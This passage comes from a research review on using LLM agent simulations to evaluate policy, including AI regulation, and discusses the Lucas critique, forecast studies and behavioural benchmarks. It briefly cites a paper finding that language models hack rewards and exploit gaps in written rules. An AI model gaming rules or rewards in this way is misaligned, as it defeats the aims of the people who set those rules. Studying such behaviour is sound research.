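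Extending the results over time was already harder. With only the first day of human data, the corrected estimate was a fall of 0.24 points. The human data alone gave a fall of 0.17, and the full experiment found 0.60. A week of data brought the corrected estimates to about 0.4. Zhang and colleagues explain that their method does not model change over time. To predict it, they would have to answer a question Lucas would also have asked, which is whether people were adapting to the experiment or reacting to something else, such as a holiday.

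The correction is itself a reduced-form relationship, because it describes how the agents' errors relate to the situation under the rules in force when the researchers collected the data. Suppose that 50% of simulated developers comply with the audit law when the real figure is 40%, and that the agents otherwise respond to fines as the analyst's trend line does. A correction fitted to these data subtracts ten points. When the fine doubles and the audit rate halves, 90% of the agents comply. The correction lowers this to 80%, but the real figure is still 40%. The remaining 40-point error comes from the change in rules, so it was absent from the data used to fit the correction.

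A government could avoid this by first trying the new rule on a random tenth of companies. That might work for a new reporting form or style of inspection letter, which would affect thousands of companies that can each respond independently. It would not work for a licence to train the most advanced models, because so few companies train them that a tenth would be one or none, and each watches what its competitors do.

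### A policy lab for data law

Sometimes there is no human sample. Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Neither Consent nor Property*, studied the market in which Chinese hospitals sell patient data to companies that train medical AI. They wanted to know which legal rules would serve society best, such as requiring patients' consent, exempting anonymised data, or making either the seller or the buyer liable when data are leaked or misused. But the deals are private and nobody publishes prices, so the usual data for estimating a structural model do not exist.

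They began with fieldwork. Between 2022 and 2025, one of them spent four months at a research institute attached to the Shanghai Data Exchange, advised two AI start-ups and conducted more than 30 interviews. Few of the sensitive deals went through. Hospital managers feared that they would take the blame if anything went wrong, and buyers judged the quality of data by the rank of the hospital that offered them. Zhang and Zhu turned these observations into equations. In simplified form, the lowest price at which a hospital will sell is

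price = (c₀ + c₁ × hospital rank + c₂ × amount of data + b × risk + e × enforcement) / α,

where α measures how much the hospital cares about money, and risk and enforcement each have three levels. The full version lets risk and enforcement reinforce each other.

The fieldwork supplied the form of the equation, and Zhang and Zhu estimated its coefficients by giving a choice experiment to DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. DeepSeek played a hospital manager with a given rank and attitude to risk, and decided whether to accept each of 24 offers to buy data, which differed in price, amount of data, risk and enforcement. As a buyer, it chose 24 times between two datasets and buying nothing. Zhang and Zhu then fitted the coefficients to its answers with a statistical model. For sellers, b was 0.71 and e was 2.98, so one step up in enforcement deterred sales about four times as much as one step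 up in risk.

These coefficients drive a simulated market on a map of China with 14,526 cells, with hospitals and AI companies placed roughly where the real ones are. Buyers approach the seller whose data they value most, the two sides bargain, and enforcement becomes stricter where trade is concentrated. The agents at this stage follow the estimated equations and don't use the language model. Zhang and Zhu then compare legal regimes by the total gains to buyers and sellers minus the harm that nobody pays for. Consent requirements and exemptions for anonymised data do not increase trade or maximise welfare. Welfare is highest when the buyer is liable for harm. This fits an old principle in the economics of law, that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, because only the buyer can protect the data after a sale.

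A strength of the design is that anyone can rerun the prompts and, as in other structural models, change a coefficient they doubt. Zhang and Zhu also argue that the obvious alternative, setting the numbers by hand, would encourage researchers to choose values that suit their conclusion.

But the coefficients describe how DeepSeek answers questions about hospitals. Their margins of error are narrow because researchers can ask a language model as many questions as they like, and those margins measure how consistent DeepSeek's answers are, not how closely they match a hospital manager's. Where the fieldwork allows a comparison, DeepSeek's answers differ from it. In the interviews, high-ranking hospitals demanded a premium because they had more to lose, and Zhang and Zhu expected c₁ to be clearly positive. The estimate from DeepSeek's answers was 0.007, indistinguishable from zero. The fieldwork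 also suggested that risk deters sellers more when enforcement is strict, but the experiment found no clear evidence of that. Zhang and Zhu dropped both terms from the equation for sellers, so on these two points the simulated market reflects DeepSeek's answers rather than the interviews.

The size of the coefficients matters as well as their direction, because the market's outcome depends on the balance of gains and harms. Zhang and Zhu cite a replication of 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects but only 46–63% of the interactions, and tended to exaggerate effect sizes. If DeepSeek exaggerates hospitals' fear of enforcement, the simulation will exaggerate the benefit of any rule that relieves that fear.

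Even a perfect copy of the hospital managers might not supply deep parameters. Managers dislike enforcement because they expect to be blamed, and a law that moves liability to the buyer is meant to change that expectation. The coefficient e is therefore likely to change with the reform, like the slope in the audit example. The choice experiment cannot show by how much, because its offers varied the risk and the strictness of enforcement but never specified who would be liable. A better version would vary liability as well, and would put the same 24 offers to some of the people from the interviews. Thirty of them would provide 720 choices, perhaps too few to estimate every interaction but enough to show whether enforcement matters four times as much as risk.

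### Comparing the parameters of models and people

In *XChoice*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) make this kind of comparison for a more ordinary decision, how to spend a day. They described each of 4,307 people from the American Time Use Survey to five language models and asked the models to divide the day's 1,440 minutes among work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and everything else. Then they fitted the same structural model to the people's days and to the simulated ones. The structural model assumes that the more time people already spend on an activity, the less they value extra time on it, and it estimates how characteristics such as age, income and race affect the value of each activity.

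The estimated weights often differed between models and people. Qi and colleagues compared each model's pattern of weights with the human pattern on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and a negative number means an opposing one. Claude 3.7 came closest to people, with 0.78 for work, while Qwen-2.5 scored below zero for work, leisure and sleep. Some of the models' weights had the wrong sign. Black respondents spent relatively more time on leisure than white respondents with similar characteristics, with a weight of 0.16, but DeepSeek-V3 gave them a weight of −0.12. Such an error would matter for a policy that affects groups differently, but an average over the whole population could hide it.

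Qi and colleagues also tried to repair the simulations by giving the models passages from academic papers on how race and marriage affect people's use of time. For married people, GPT-4o's similarity to the human pattern rose from 0.28 to 0.74, but DeepSeek-V3's fell from 0.70 to −0.02. Adding human knowledge to the prompt can therefore make a good agent worse, and a researcher without human data for comparison would not notice.

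Qi and colleagues refer to the Lucas critique and test whether their parameters are stable. They slightly shifted the mix of earnings, ages, races or marital statuses in the data and re-estimated the weights. The weights changed less than the coefficients of an ordinary regression did. When the racial mix changed, for example, the weights changed by about 15% and the regression coefficients by about 75%. This is a reasonable statistical check, but it changes only who is in the sample and not the rules they live under. A test of Lucas's point would need something like a new legal limit on working hours. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that structural parameters may still drift when a regime changes greatly.

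### A language model as the policymaker

Another option is to simulate the public with a structural model and use the language model to choose policy. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, connect a small version of Qwen to six DSGE models. In each round, Qwen receives the state of the economy and a summary of how economic news has changed, and chooses a policy action, such as a change in interest rates, within fixed limits. The DSGE model calculates what happens next, and Qwen receives a score based on how far the economy is from its targets. They plan to train Qwen on these scores until it chooses better policies.

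The language model plays the central bank, and equations represent households and firms. The project therefore provides no evidence on whether language models can imitate people who face a new rule. It also doesn't yet show that they make good policymakers, because the tables for the trained models still contain placeholders. The results so far come from checks on the simulators and from actions that the researchers chose by hand. In one of these, a large interest rate cut in a recession worsened the score from 216 to 248. The score covered too short a period to include most of the cut's benefits, so a language model trained on it would have learned to do nothing.

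This division of labour does not get round the Lucas critique, even though DSGE models work out behaviour anew when the rule changes. Qwen's actions enter the simulators as temporary shocks that fade over time, much like the yearly surprises in the older method of Sims and Zha. The simulated public therefore goes on expecting the old rule, however regularly Qwen departs from it. To evaluate Qwen as a policymaker whom people come to understand, Dubey and colleagues would have to work out what rule it follows, put that rule into the DSGE model and solve for everyone's behaviour again. Doing the same for AI regulation would also require equations for how developers respond to audits, licences and one another, with parameters estimated from real companies.

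## The view that simulations should help people prepare, not forecast effects

The company data that a structural forecast needs may take years to collect, and officials have to prepare for new AI rules before then. Some researchers would therefore stop using simulations to make forecasts. Chen (2026) argues in *Human-Simulation Interaction* that simulations are most useful to policymakers for exploring what might happen and finding questions they hadn't thought of.

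The idea that models can be useful without forecasting is an old one. Schelling's model of segregation showed that mild preferences about neighbours are enough to produce strong segregation, though it did not forecast the make-up of any city. In 1993 Steve Bankes distinguished two ways of using models. An analyst can put everything known about a system into one model and treat the model as a substitute for the system. When too little is known for that, the analyst can run many plausible models and look for the conditions under which a policy succeeds or fails.

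The Lucas critique is an objection to forecasts, so a simulation that makes none may escape it, depending on how officials use the output.

### What each use requires

The least demanding use of a simulation is to find consequences that everyone had overlooked. A simulated consequence only has to be possible, and people must be able to check it without the simulation, as the regulator in the reporting law example could by asking companies. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) makes this case for AI regulation in general, arguing that companies adapt to rules in ways that can move harm elsewhere and that a simulation may reveal such effects before a law comes into force. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can find gaps in written rules. The agents don't have to be typical to find a gap, and a lawyer can confirm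 it by reading the rule.

However, a search that finds no problems is weak evidence that none exist, because language models tend to give similar answers and a hundred runs may cover the same few possibilities. Some surprising results also come from the quirks of a single model, which is why *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* recommends checking whether a pattern appears in different families of models. That check is sensible for a claim about social behaviour, but a gap in a rule is real even if only one model exposes it.

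A simulation used to draw out experts' knowledge can serve that purpose even if it is wrong, as long as the experts can spot the errors and explain them. To do so, they need first-hand experience of the situation and a simulation whose workings they can inspect.

Rehearsing a response takes more realism because people who practise with simulated crowds or companies learn to expect what the agents do. The agents therefore have to be realistic in the ways that matter for the trainees' decisions. The best test is whether people who trained with the simulation do better in a drill than people who trained without it.

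Simulations can also help researchers choose what to test on people. Those tests will reveal which high-ranked ideas are poor, but good ideas that rank low in the simulation may never be tested. For the simulation to be useful, researchers must choose good ideas more often with it than without it, and they can only check this by testing some low-ranked ideas too. Suppose an AI regulator has twenty versions of an inspection letter and can test only five on real companies. It could test the four that ranked highest in the simulation and one chosen at random from the rest. Over several rounds, it would learn whether the high-ranked letters work better than the others.

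### Planning for an emergency at a graduation

In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) describe 16 months of work with a university's emergency preparedness team. They worked mainly with five people: a senior director for disaster recovery, a senior director for the university's reputation, the director for social media and two preparedness specialists.

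In the first version, 100 agents played students discussing an official lockdown message online. The team cared about the subject but doubted that anyone could check the results, since much of the real conversation would happen in private groups. Together they switched to the annual graduation ceremony, where anyone can watch how the crowd leaves the stadium.

After seeing a version with 500 agents in a simplified stadium, the team listed what was missing, including aisles, bottlenecks, volunteer coordinators and people who need a ramp. The researchers added these and increased the number of agents to 3,000, and the team then began to use the simulation for planning. One director noticed that congestion started well before the exits, at points where students heading for distant exits ran into one another. This helped the team think about where to place volunteers. The team also used recordings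 of the simulation to train coordinators before the 2025 ceremony.

The researchers then watched the real event. More than half of the people there were family and friends, and the worst congestion formed near the family seats as students went to find them. The simulation had left families out. The next version had nearly 13,000 agents, including relatives. GPT-4.1 generated each agent's intended destination and its messages to its group, and ordinary code moved the agents through the crowd. The team judged that a routine departure in the simulation matched their own experience.

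In August 2025 the team compared evacuation plans for severe weather and a bomb threat by how long 80% of the agents took to leave. Moving the coordinators, one of the team's first ideas, made little difference. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time by 23% in severe weather, and that proposal went to a feasibility review. The team adopted two other changes. It now trains coordinators to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat is confined to one place, and it uses different procedures for different types of emergency.

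Li, Das and Shirado draw three lessons for designers. The first is to start with a scenario that policymakers can check against experience, and move on to uncertain ones once they trust the simulation. The second is to show policymakers early, flawed versions, because people often can't list what matters until they see it missing. The third is to develop the simulation and the plans together, focusing on decisions that the people involved have the power to make. In a bomb threat, for instance, the local police take command, which limits what the university can change.

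The advice about flawed versions has good support, since nobody had mentioned families in the early discussions of what the simulation needed. The advice about trust is riskier, because the team had seen the simulation match a calm crowd, which does not establish that agents will respond correctly to new conditions. This problem arose in *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026), when five preparedness professionals tried a faster, interactive version with 12,278 agents. When a simulated gunman attacked, the agents gathered in orderly groups. One participant recognised this as unrealistic and, by questioning the agents, found that they were reaching agreement with their group before they moved. Volunteers who had rehearsed with this simulation would have prepared for unrealistic crowd behaviour.

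The same sessions revealed a consequence that the team had not raised in its tabletop exercises, in which members talk through an emergency together. Under some conditions only one accessible exit was available, so people who needed a ramp had to cross the whole stadium during the attack. Anyone can confirm this on a map, so the finding does not depend on how well a language model imitates frightened people. But a map and a checklist might have been enough to find it, and the study had no comparison group that planned without the simulation. The earlier study also did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer.

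### How far AI regulation resembles a stadium

Li, Das and Shirado expect their approach to work best where people can regularly observe the ordinary situation, policymakers control the measures, and results can be stated in practical units, such as minutes or hospital beds. They are more doubtful about national security strategy and online misinformation. These areas often lack a stable situation to compare with, and no single body controls the main decisions.

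Parts of AI regulation meet these conditions. An agency that receives incident reports can observe how long its staff take to handle them, simulate a sudden rise in reports and change its own procedures. A licensing scheme for advanced models is closer to the misinformation case, because there is no data from an ordinary year of licensing to start from, and much depends on courts, foreign governments and the companies.

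The experts would also have different motives. A crowd generally wants the evacuation plan to work, so the preparedness team had good reason to point out mistakes. A developer may gain from getting around a rule and has little reason to tell the regulator how it would do so. Developers shown a flawed simulation might therefore reveal less of what they know, or offer only the corrections that suit them.

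### A search through two billion combinations

Julia Barnett and colleagues apply simulation to AI policy itself in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*. They use language models to narrow down a long list of proposals for reducing three harms that generative AI might cause through the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. The proposals came from members of the public and included making publishers disclose their use of AI. There were 31 proposals on political manipulation alone, which can be combined in about two billion (2³¹) ways.

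Each combination receives a score:

score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support.

The weights α, β and γ represent how much the user cares about each part. To estimate harm reduction, the researchers started with three short stories about the harm, set in the United States about five years ahead. A language model rewrote each story as if the measures were in force. OpenAI's o3-mini then rated how severe the harm was and how many people it affected in both versions, and the researchers used the drop in ratings as the measure of harm reduction. The four researchers rated the costs themselves, while members of the public rated how much they agreed with each measure and what priority it deserved.

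A genetic algorithm searches for high-scoring combinations. It starts with random ones, mixes those that score well, makes occasional random changes and repeats. One search cost between $60 and $180 and took a couple of days. The weights greatly affected the results, which the table averages over the three harms.

| What counts | Measures chosen | Fall in severity (on a 5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
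| Only harm reduction | 11 | 1.76 |
| Mostly harm reduction | 5 | 1.58 |
| Harm reduction and cost equally | 3 | 1.67 |
| All three equally | 1 | 1.28 |

When harm reduction was the only criterion, the algorithm often chose measures that the researchers had ruled out as legally or technically impossible. The lists in the other rows are short partly because the formula adds up the measures' costs but averages their public support. Each extra measure therefore raises the total cost, but raises the average support only if it is more popular than the average of those already chosen.

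o3-mini's severity ratings correlated at 0.79 with those of 109 Americans who read some of the 18 test stories. This suggests that the model rates stories much as the public does, but it isn't evidence that the measures would turn the first story into the second. No agents represent the publishers or technology companies, so a company evades a rule only if the model happens to write that into the story. Barnett and colleagues say they measure perceived rather than actual harm reduction. They insist that simulations should only support decision-makers, and they want people to review every suggestion. They have not yet tried the method with policymakers.

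### When officials take exploration for a forecast

An official who sees "1.76" next to a list of measures may still read it as a forecast. Chen thinks language models make this mistake more likely. Users of older simulations could move sliders and compare many runs, but users of a language model describe a scenario and get a fluent reply, which feels like consulting an oracle. Policymakers who see only the interface are most at risk of this mistake. Chen wants designers to encourage comparison instead, but concedes that exploration can produce false confidence as well as insight. The argument is plausible, though Chen does not test it with officials.

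Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, warn that even a provisional result can gain authority once it enters the official record, and that later models may then take it as their baseline. They also worry about misuse, since a simulation that helps to protect a crowd could help somebody attack it. They propose three preconditions:

- Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. Past data on these groups partly reflect discrimination, so developers should also check the simulation against the groups' own accounts and state what it cannot capture.
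- Nobody should simulate a population without its participation. Affected people should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and should have a chance to contest the interpretation before it informs a recommendation.
- Nobody should simulate without accountability. The record should name whoever commissioned the simulation, chose the scenarios and validated the results. The commissioner should not control the validation, and affected people need a way to challenge how officials use the simulation.

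Some of these preconditions fit AI law better than others. Luo and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who have little power, but a test of an AI law may simulate a handful of wealthy companies with a stake in the result. If those companies helped choose the scenarios, they could gain influence over the rule. Independent validation would then matter more, as would the participation of the workers and users the law is supposed to protect.

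### Ranking policies requires a prediction

*Modeling Social Systems* (2025) asks modellers to say whether they want to explore, explain or predict. Stating the aim helps, but some work that researchers call exploration still relies on prediction. The preparedness team dropped a proposed exit behind the stage because it was slower in the simulation than the northwest exit. Barnett's algorithm discards combinations of measures in the same way.

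A simulation can rank two policies correctly if it gets the sign of the difference between them right, even if it gets the size wrong. But the errors that the Lucas critique describes can reverse the sign, because they differ between policies. In the audit example, suppose the legislature can either double the fine to 40 million, which halves the audit rate to one in ten, or keep the fine at 20 million and pay for audits of three developers in ten. Real compliance would be 40% under the first policy and 60% under the second. Agents that learned to react only to fines would show 80% and 40%, so an official who relied on them even for an informal ranking would choose the worse policy.

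Some rankings hold under more conditions than this one. The northwest exit was close to the worst congestion, and it helped in both severe weather and a bomb threat unless the bomb was near that exit. Bankes's approach is to check this systematically by varying whatever is uncertain and seeing whether the ranking changes. In the audit example, an analyst could try both agents that respond to the audit rate and agents that ignore it. The ranking would differ between the two, showing the official that the choice depends on how developers react to audits. But if all the agents came from one language model and ignored the audit rate, the ranking could stay the same in every run and still be wrong.

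## Do agents respond to changed incentives as people do?

Supporters and critics of these simulations disagree about whether agents can reason about a new rule or mostly repeat what people did under the old ones. Researchers can test this by changing a rule or a payoff and measuring whether simulated behaviour moves about as far as real behaviour, as it should if agents can reason about the change. Many studies have compared the predicted and actual effects of experimental treatments, such as a persuasive message or a new default. A few have changed the payoffs of a well-known game so that the familiar behaviour is no longer rewarded, which is closer to what Lucas had in mind.

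### Predicting the effects of experiments

The working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments. It reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, before any adjustment for measurement error. The version in *Nature*, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In a second archive, which contains 15 megastudies and 606 effects, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of expert forecasters.

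GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology. Cui, Li and Zhou had found the same tendency in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, which repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 as the participant. Only 19% of the replications' confidence intervals contained the original effect size. When the original study had found no effect, the replication produced a significant one 72% of the time.

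A high correlation and wrong magnitudes are compatible because a correlation ignores scale. If

predicted effect = a + k × actual effect,

the correlation is a perfect 1 for any a and any positive k. Suppose that three measures would raise compliance with an AI law by 2, 4 and 6 percentage points, and a simulation predicts 4, 8 and 12. The ranking is right, but an official who wants a gain of at least 5 points would adopt the second measure by mistake. With a = 8 and k = 1, a measure that lowers compliance by 2 points would appear to raise it by 6, and the correlation would still be perfect.

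*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) shows how much of GPT-4's error came from the scale of its predictions. The paper reanalyses 156 effects from the archive and compares GPT-4 with a baseline that predicts zero for every effect. The mean squared error of GPT-4's raw predictions was only 10% lower than the baseline's. Multiplying the predictions by a single factor, estimated from the other experiments in the archive, made the error 66% lower than the baseline's.

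They also counted how often a prediction was within 0.2 standard deviations of the human effect, allowing for statistical uncertainty. GPT-4 passed this test for 58 of the 156 effects, while always predicting zero passed for 72. Predicting zero would also have passed for 42 of GPT-4's 58 successes. The other 16 are better evidence that GPT-4 responded to the treatments, since a simulation that ignored the treatments would have had only one or two such successes by chance.

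A simulation can match a small policy effect even if its agents don't respond to the policy. In the audit example, the doubled fine and the lower audit rate leave real compliance at 40%. Agents that never read the rule and comply 40% of the time regardless would match that result exactly. To be convincing, a simulation's track record therefore has to include tests on policies that changed behaviour a lot.

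Rescaling works only if k stays the same in the next application. Shao and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on two experiments that told people how many others in their country supported action on climate change. People's beliefs about what others think shifted by 0.351 standard deviations, and Sonnet's by 0.065, less than a fifth as much. Shao and colleagues chose to emphasise this result after seeing the data, so it deserves some caution. Still, halving Sonnet's predictions to correct for GPT-4's exaggeration would have made them worse.

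### Forecasts by newer models

The survey experiments mostly measured what people said after reading something, whereas field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, and found that experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas could be much harder to predict.

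The most favourable recent evidence comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave six models, without internet access, plans that economists had registered before running their experiments, and asked how large each effect would be. Each model forecast only results that became public after its training data ended. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

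The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 of the questions, from 21 papers. Half of its forecasts missed by less than about 0.05 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.030 for the older GPT-5.1 on the same papers and 0.040 for always forecasting zero. A line fitted to Astra's forecasts and the actual results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean the forecasts had the right scale, so there was no sign of GPT-4's doubling. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%.

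These results suggest that language models know something about how people respond to treatments. They do not validate simulated societies, because Vivalt's models read a research plan and forecast the results as an expert would, without playing the people in the study. Anthis and colleagues had recommended this approach to avoid overly agreeable agents. Nearly all the papers also reported randomised trials, and in a typical trial some people receive a treatment while the laws and markets around them stay the same. The models also tended to do better with longer plans, which describe exactly who will receive what, whereas a proposal for licensing AI models usually leaves much of that open.

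### Digital twins and realistic answers

A digital twin is a language model given detailed information about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. If vague personas were the main problem, twins should do much better than ordinary agents.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They then ran 19 new studies on 1,784 of these people and compared 164 outcomes with the twins' answers. The table shows the average correlation between people and models, and an accuracy score where 1 is perfect.

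| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The extra information barely improved accuracy. The twins' average answer to a question was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average, which made it about as informative as asking ten people. Peng and colleagues describe five distortions, one of which is that the twins were too rational.

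Weak correlations also limit how much twins can add to a human sample. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) shows that even unlimited twins can reduce the number of human participants needed by at most a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation, which is 4% at a correlation of 0.20.

Digital twins can mispredict individuals and still correctly estimate the effect of a rule change, as long as their average error is the same under the old and new rules. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes Patryk Perkowski's formal version of this condition.

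*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether models that give realistic answers also estimate treatment effects accurately. It used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had received either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. Three small, older models answered in the role of each participant. Their answers differed from the real ones by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, only slightly more than the 23 to 24 points for ordinary regressions. But their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error. Across countries, the realism of the answers was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the estimated effects, with a correlation of 0.10.

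Li and Ji then tried to improve the prompts. They judged candidate prompts on the 5,093 participants who had seen no message, because someone testing a new policy would likewise have data only from the old conditions. A prompt that included examples of similar people's responses produced the most realistic answers but made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the predicted effect on people's actions rose from 8 points to 44. A prompt based on a psychological theory of how values lead to action made the predicted effects more accurate in eight of nine comparisons, although it did not reliably make the answers more realistic. This gives some support to Manning and Horton's preference for instructions taken from theory. It also suggests that calibrating simulated AI companies to present-day compliance may not improve forecasts of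 how they would respond to a new policy.

The largest errors were in people's actions. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with taking action in the human data, but between 0.39 and 0.75 in the simulations, depending on the prompt. The models seem to have inferred actions partly from attitudes. When Li and Ji rewrote some of the messages to argue the opposite, simulated attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but simulated actions followed no consistent pattern. A simulation of AI developers with a similar fault would show them acting on their stated concern for safety more often than real developers do.

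Newer models can have these problems too. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to create twins of the participants in two experiments on defaults, with 600 people in each. The experiments compared asking people to opt in to organ donation or green energy with asking them to opt out. The twins gave substantially biased estimates of both effects, even though the prompts contained each person's full profile.

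### Recent models in economic games

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) compared 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with records of real people playing economic games and answering personality surveys. In one task, models predicted a person's next move in a game from that person's earlier moves. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 5, was off by an average of 17.7 on a scale from 0 to 100.

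Models that were better at economics did not always predict people better. Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 95% of the questions from an international economics contest. But when it had to reproduce how a population would play the first round of a game, its choices were about 13 times as far from the human ones as two samples of people would be from each other. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, matched the human choices more closely but answered only 38% of the contest questions correctly.

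The leading general-purpose models' answers also varied too little, with an average of between 53% and 70% of the human spread, compared with 93% for Centaur. For a decision such as whether to comply with a law, too little spread can exaggerate the effect of a policy even when the average is correct. In the audit example, the cost of testing varies evenly between $0 and $10 million, so raising the expected penalty from $4 million to $5 million increases compliance from 40% to 50%. If simulated costs have the same average but half the spread, they run from $2.5 million to $7.5 million, and the same change increases compliance from 30% to 50%, twice the real effect.

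Training models on human data may reduce this problem. When Huang and colleagues further trained two open models on about 650,000 examples, the models came 46% to 63% closer to the human distributions, but their predictions of individuals improved by only 4% to 12%. The benchmark compares models with people under the same rules, so it doesn't show whether these gains would hold if the incentives changed.

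### An ultimatum game with a better fallback

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) changed the incentives that agents faced. In August 2026, twelve open-weight models completed 9,115 runs of SILICA, a set of tests with five environments: a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a group of bargaining games, the game in which players request between 11 and 20, and the naming game. A few hours before the first run, Bin Tareaf published the human figures for comparison and how close a match had to be.

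The most informative test uses the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide 100 points, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both normally get nothing. A responder who cares only about points should accept any offer, but people often reject offers below about a third because they find them unfair. Bin Tareaf changed only the responder's payoff for rejecting an offer, from 0 to 40 points. A responder who wants more points should now reject every offer below 40 and accept every offer above 40.

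This is a small-scale test of the Lucas critique. The fallback payment is part of the rules, λ in Lucas's notation, and the lowest acceptable offer is a pattern of behaviour, θ. Under the usual rules, "people refuse offers of less than a third" holds reliably, like the analyst's trend line in the audit example. When the fallback changes, an agent that has only learned this pattern will still refuse offers up to about 30, while one that works out its response from the payoffs will refuse offers up to 40. The minimum-wage simulation could not be used to distinguish these two kinds of agent in this way.

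The two kinds of agent behave differently only when the offer is between about 30 and 40 points. In the first version of the test, most models never received such an offer, because the same model played both sides and its proposals usually fell outside that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, twenty times each under both sets of payoffs.

| Threshold after the fallback rose to 40 | Models |
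|---|---|
| Where the payoffs put it | 1 |
| Moved part of the way | 2 |
| Moved in the wrong direction | 2 |
| Did not move | 3 |
| Appeared for the first time, at 30 | 1 |
| No threshold | 3 |

The successful model was R1-Distill, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger DeepSeek model. It refused offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-14B adjusted partially, from refusing offers up to 25 to refusing offers up to 33. Qwen2.5-14B became less demanding when its fallback improved, lowering its threshold from 33 to 10. Qwen3-8B, one of the models with no threshold, accepted every offer, including 10 points when refusing would have given it 40.

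Qwen3-32B behaved most like the analyst in the audit example. It had no threshold in the ordinary game. Under the new payoffs, it refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which left it 7 and 3 points worse off. This threshold was close to the one usually reported for people in the ordinary game, so Bin Tareaf considers it memorised.

In a ten-round variant of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always gave a higher payoff than defecting, even in the last round. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of the final ones. People often defect at the end of the ordinary game, when the other player can no longer retaliate, but they would have no reason to in this variant. Three of the ten models compared made the same kind of mistake.

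### Cooperation and punishment

In SILICA's public goods game, four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool pays 0.4 points to each player, so the group gains 1.6 points but the contributor gets back only 0.4. People typically contribute about half of their points at first and much less by the end, as they see others holding back.

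In the first round, eight of the eleven models with enough data came close to the human average. In the tenth and last round, none did. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same and one contributed less. When simulated players instead followed a simple hand-written rule to contribute more when others did, contributions fell from 48% to 7%, reproducing the human decline that ten of the language models missed. The older method of agent-based modelling did better here, but it had been designed to capture this pattern. A test of an AI law can have the same problem, because companies will watch how their competitors respond and adjust over several years.

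In a second version of the game, players can punish one another by spending 1 point to take 3 points from another player, such as one who contributed little. Punishment raised contributions in the one experiment with people that Bin Tareaf used for comparison. In the simulations, it significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. In one of them, the fall equaled 53% of the points each player received. Contributions generally fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment, and didn't change in the two that never used it.

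This comparison is the closest thing in SILICA to a policy evaluation, because it adds an enforcement mechanism and measures the change in behaviour. Four models got the direction of that change wrong. An official who relied on them to judge a scheme in which AI companies penalise one another for breaking safety commitments might reject it even if it would work.

Some results also depended on details that should not matter. Listing the two possible actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and by 40 for Llama 3.1. Changes of this kind had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons. But testing a new policy usually requires a new prompt, and if that prompt also lists the options in a different order, the effect of the order could easily exceed the effect of the policy. Researchers can guard against this by running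 each policy with several orders and formats.

### Correct choices and human choices

R1-Distill followed the changed incentive correctly, but that does not mean it responded as people would. In the ordinary ultimatum game, a responder earns the most points by accepting every offer, but people reject some. Bin Tareaf has human data only for the original payoffs, so SILICA cannot show what people would do with a fallback of 40.

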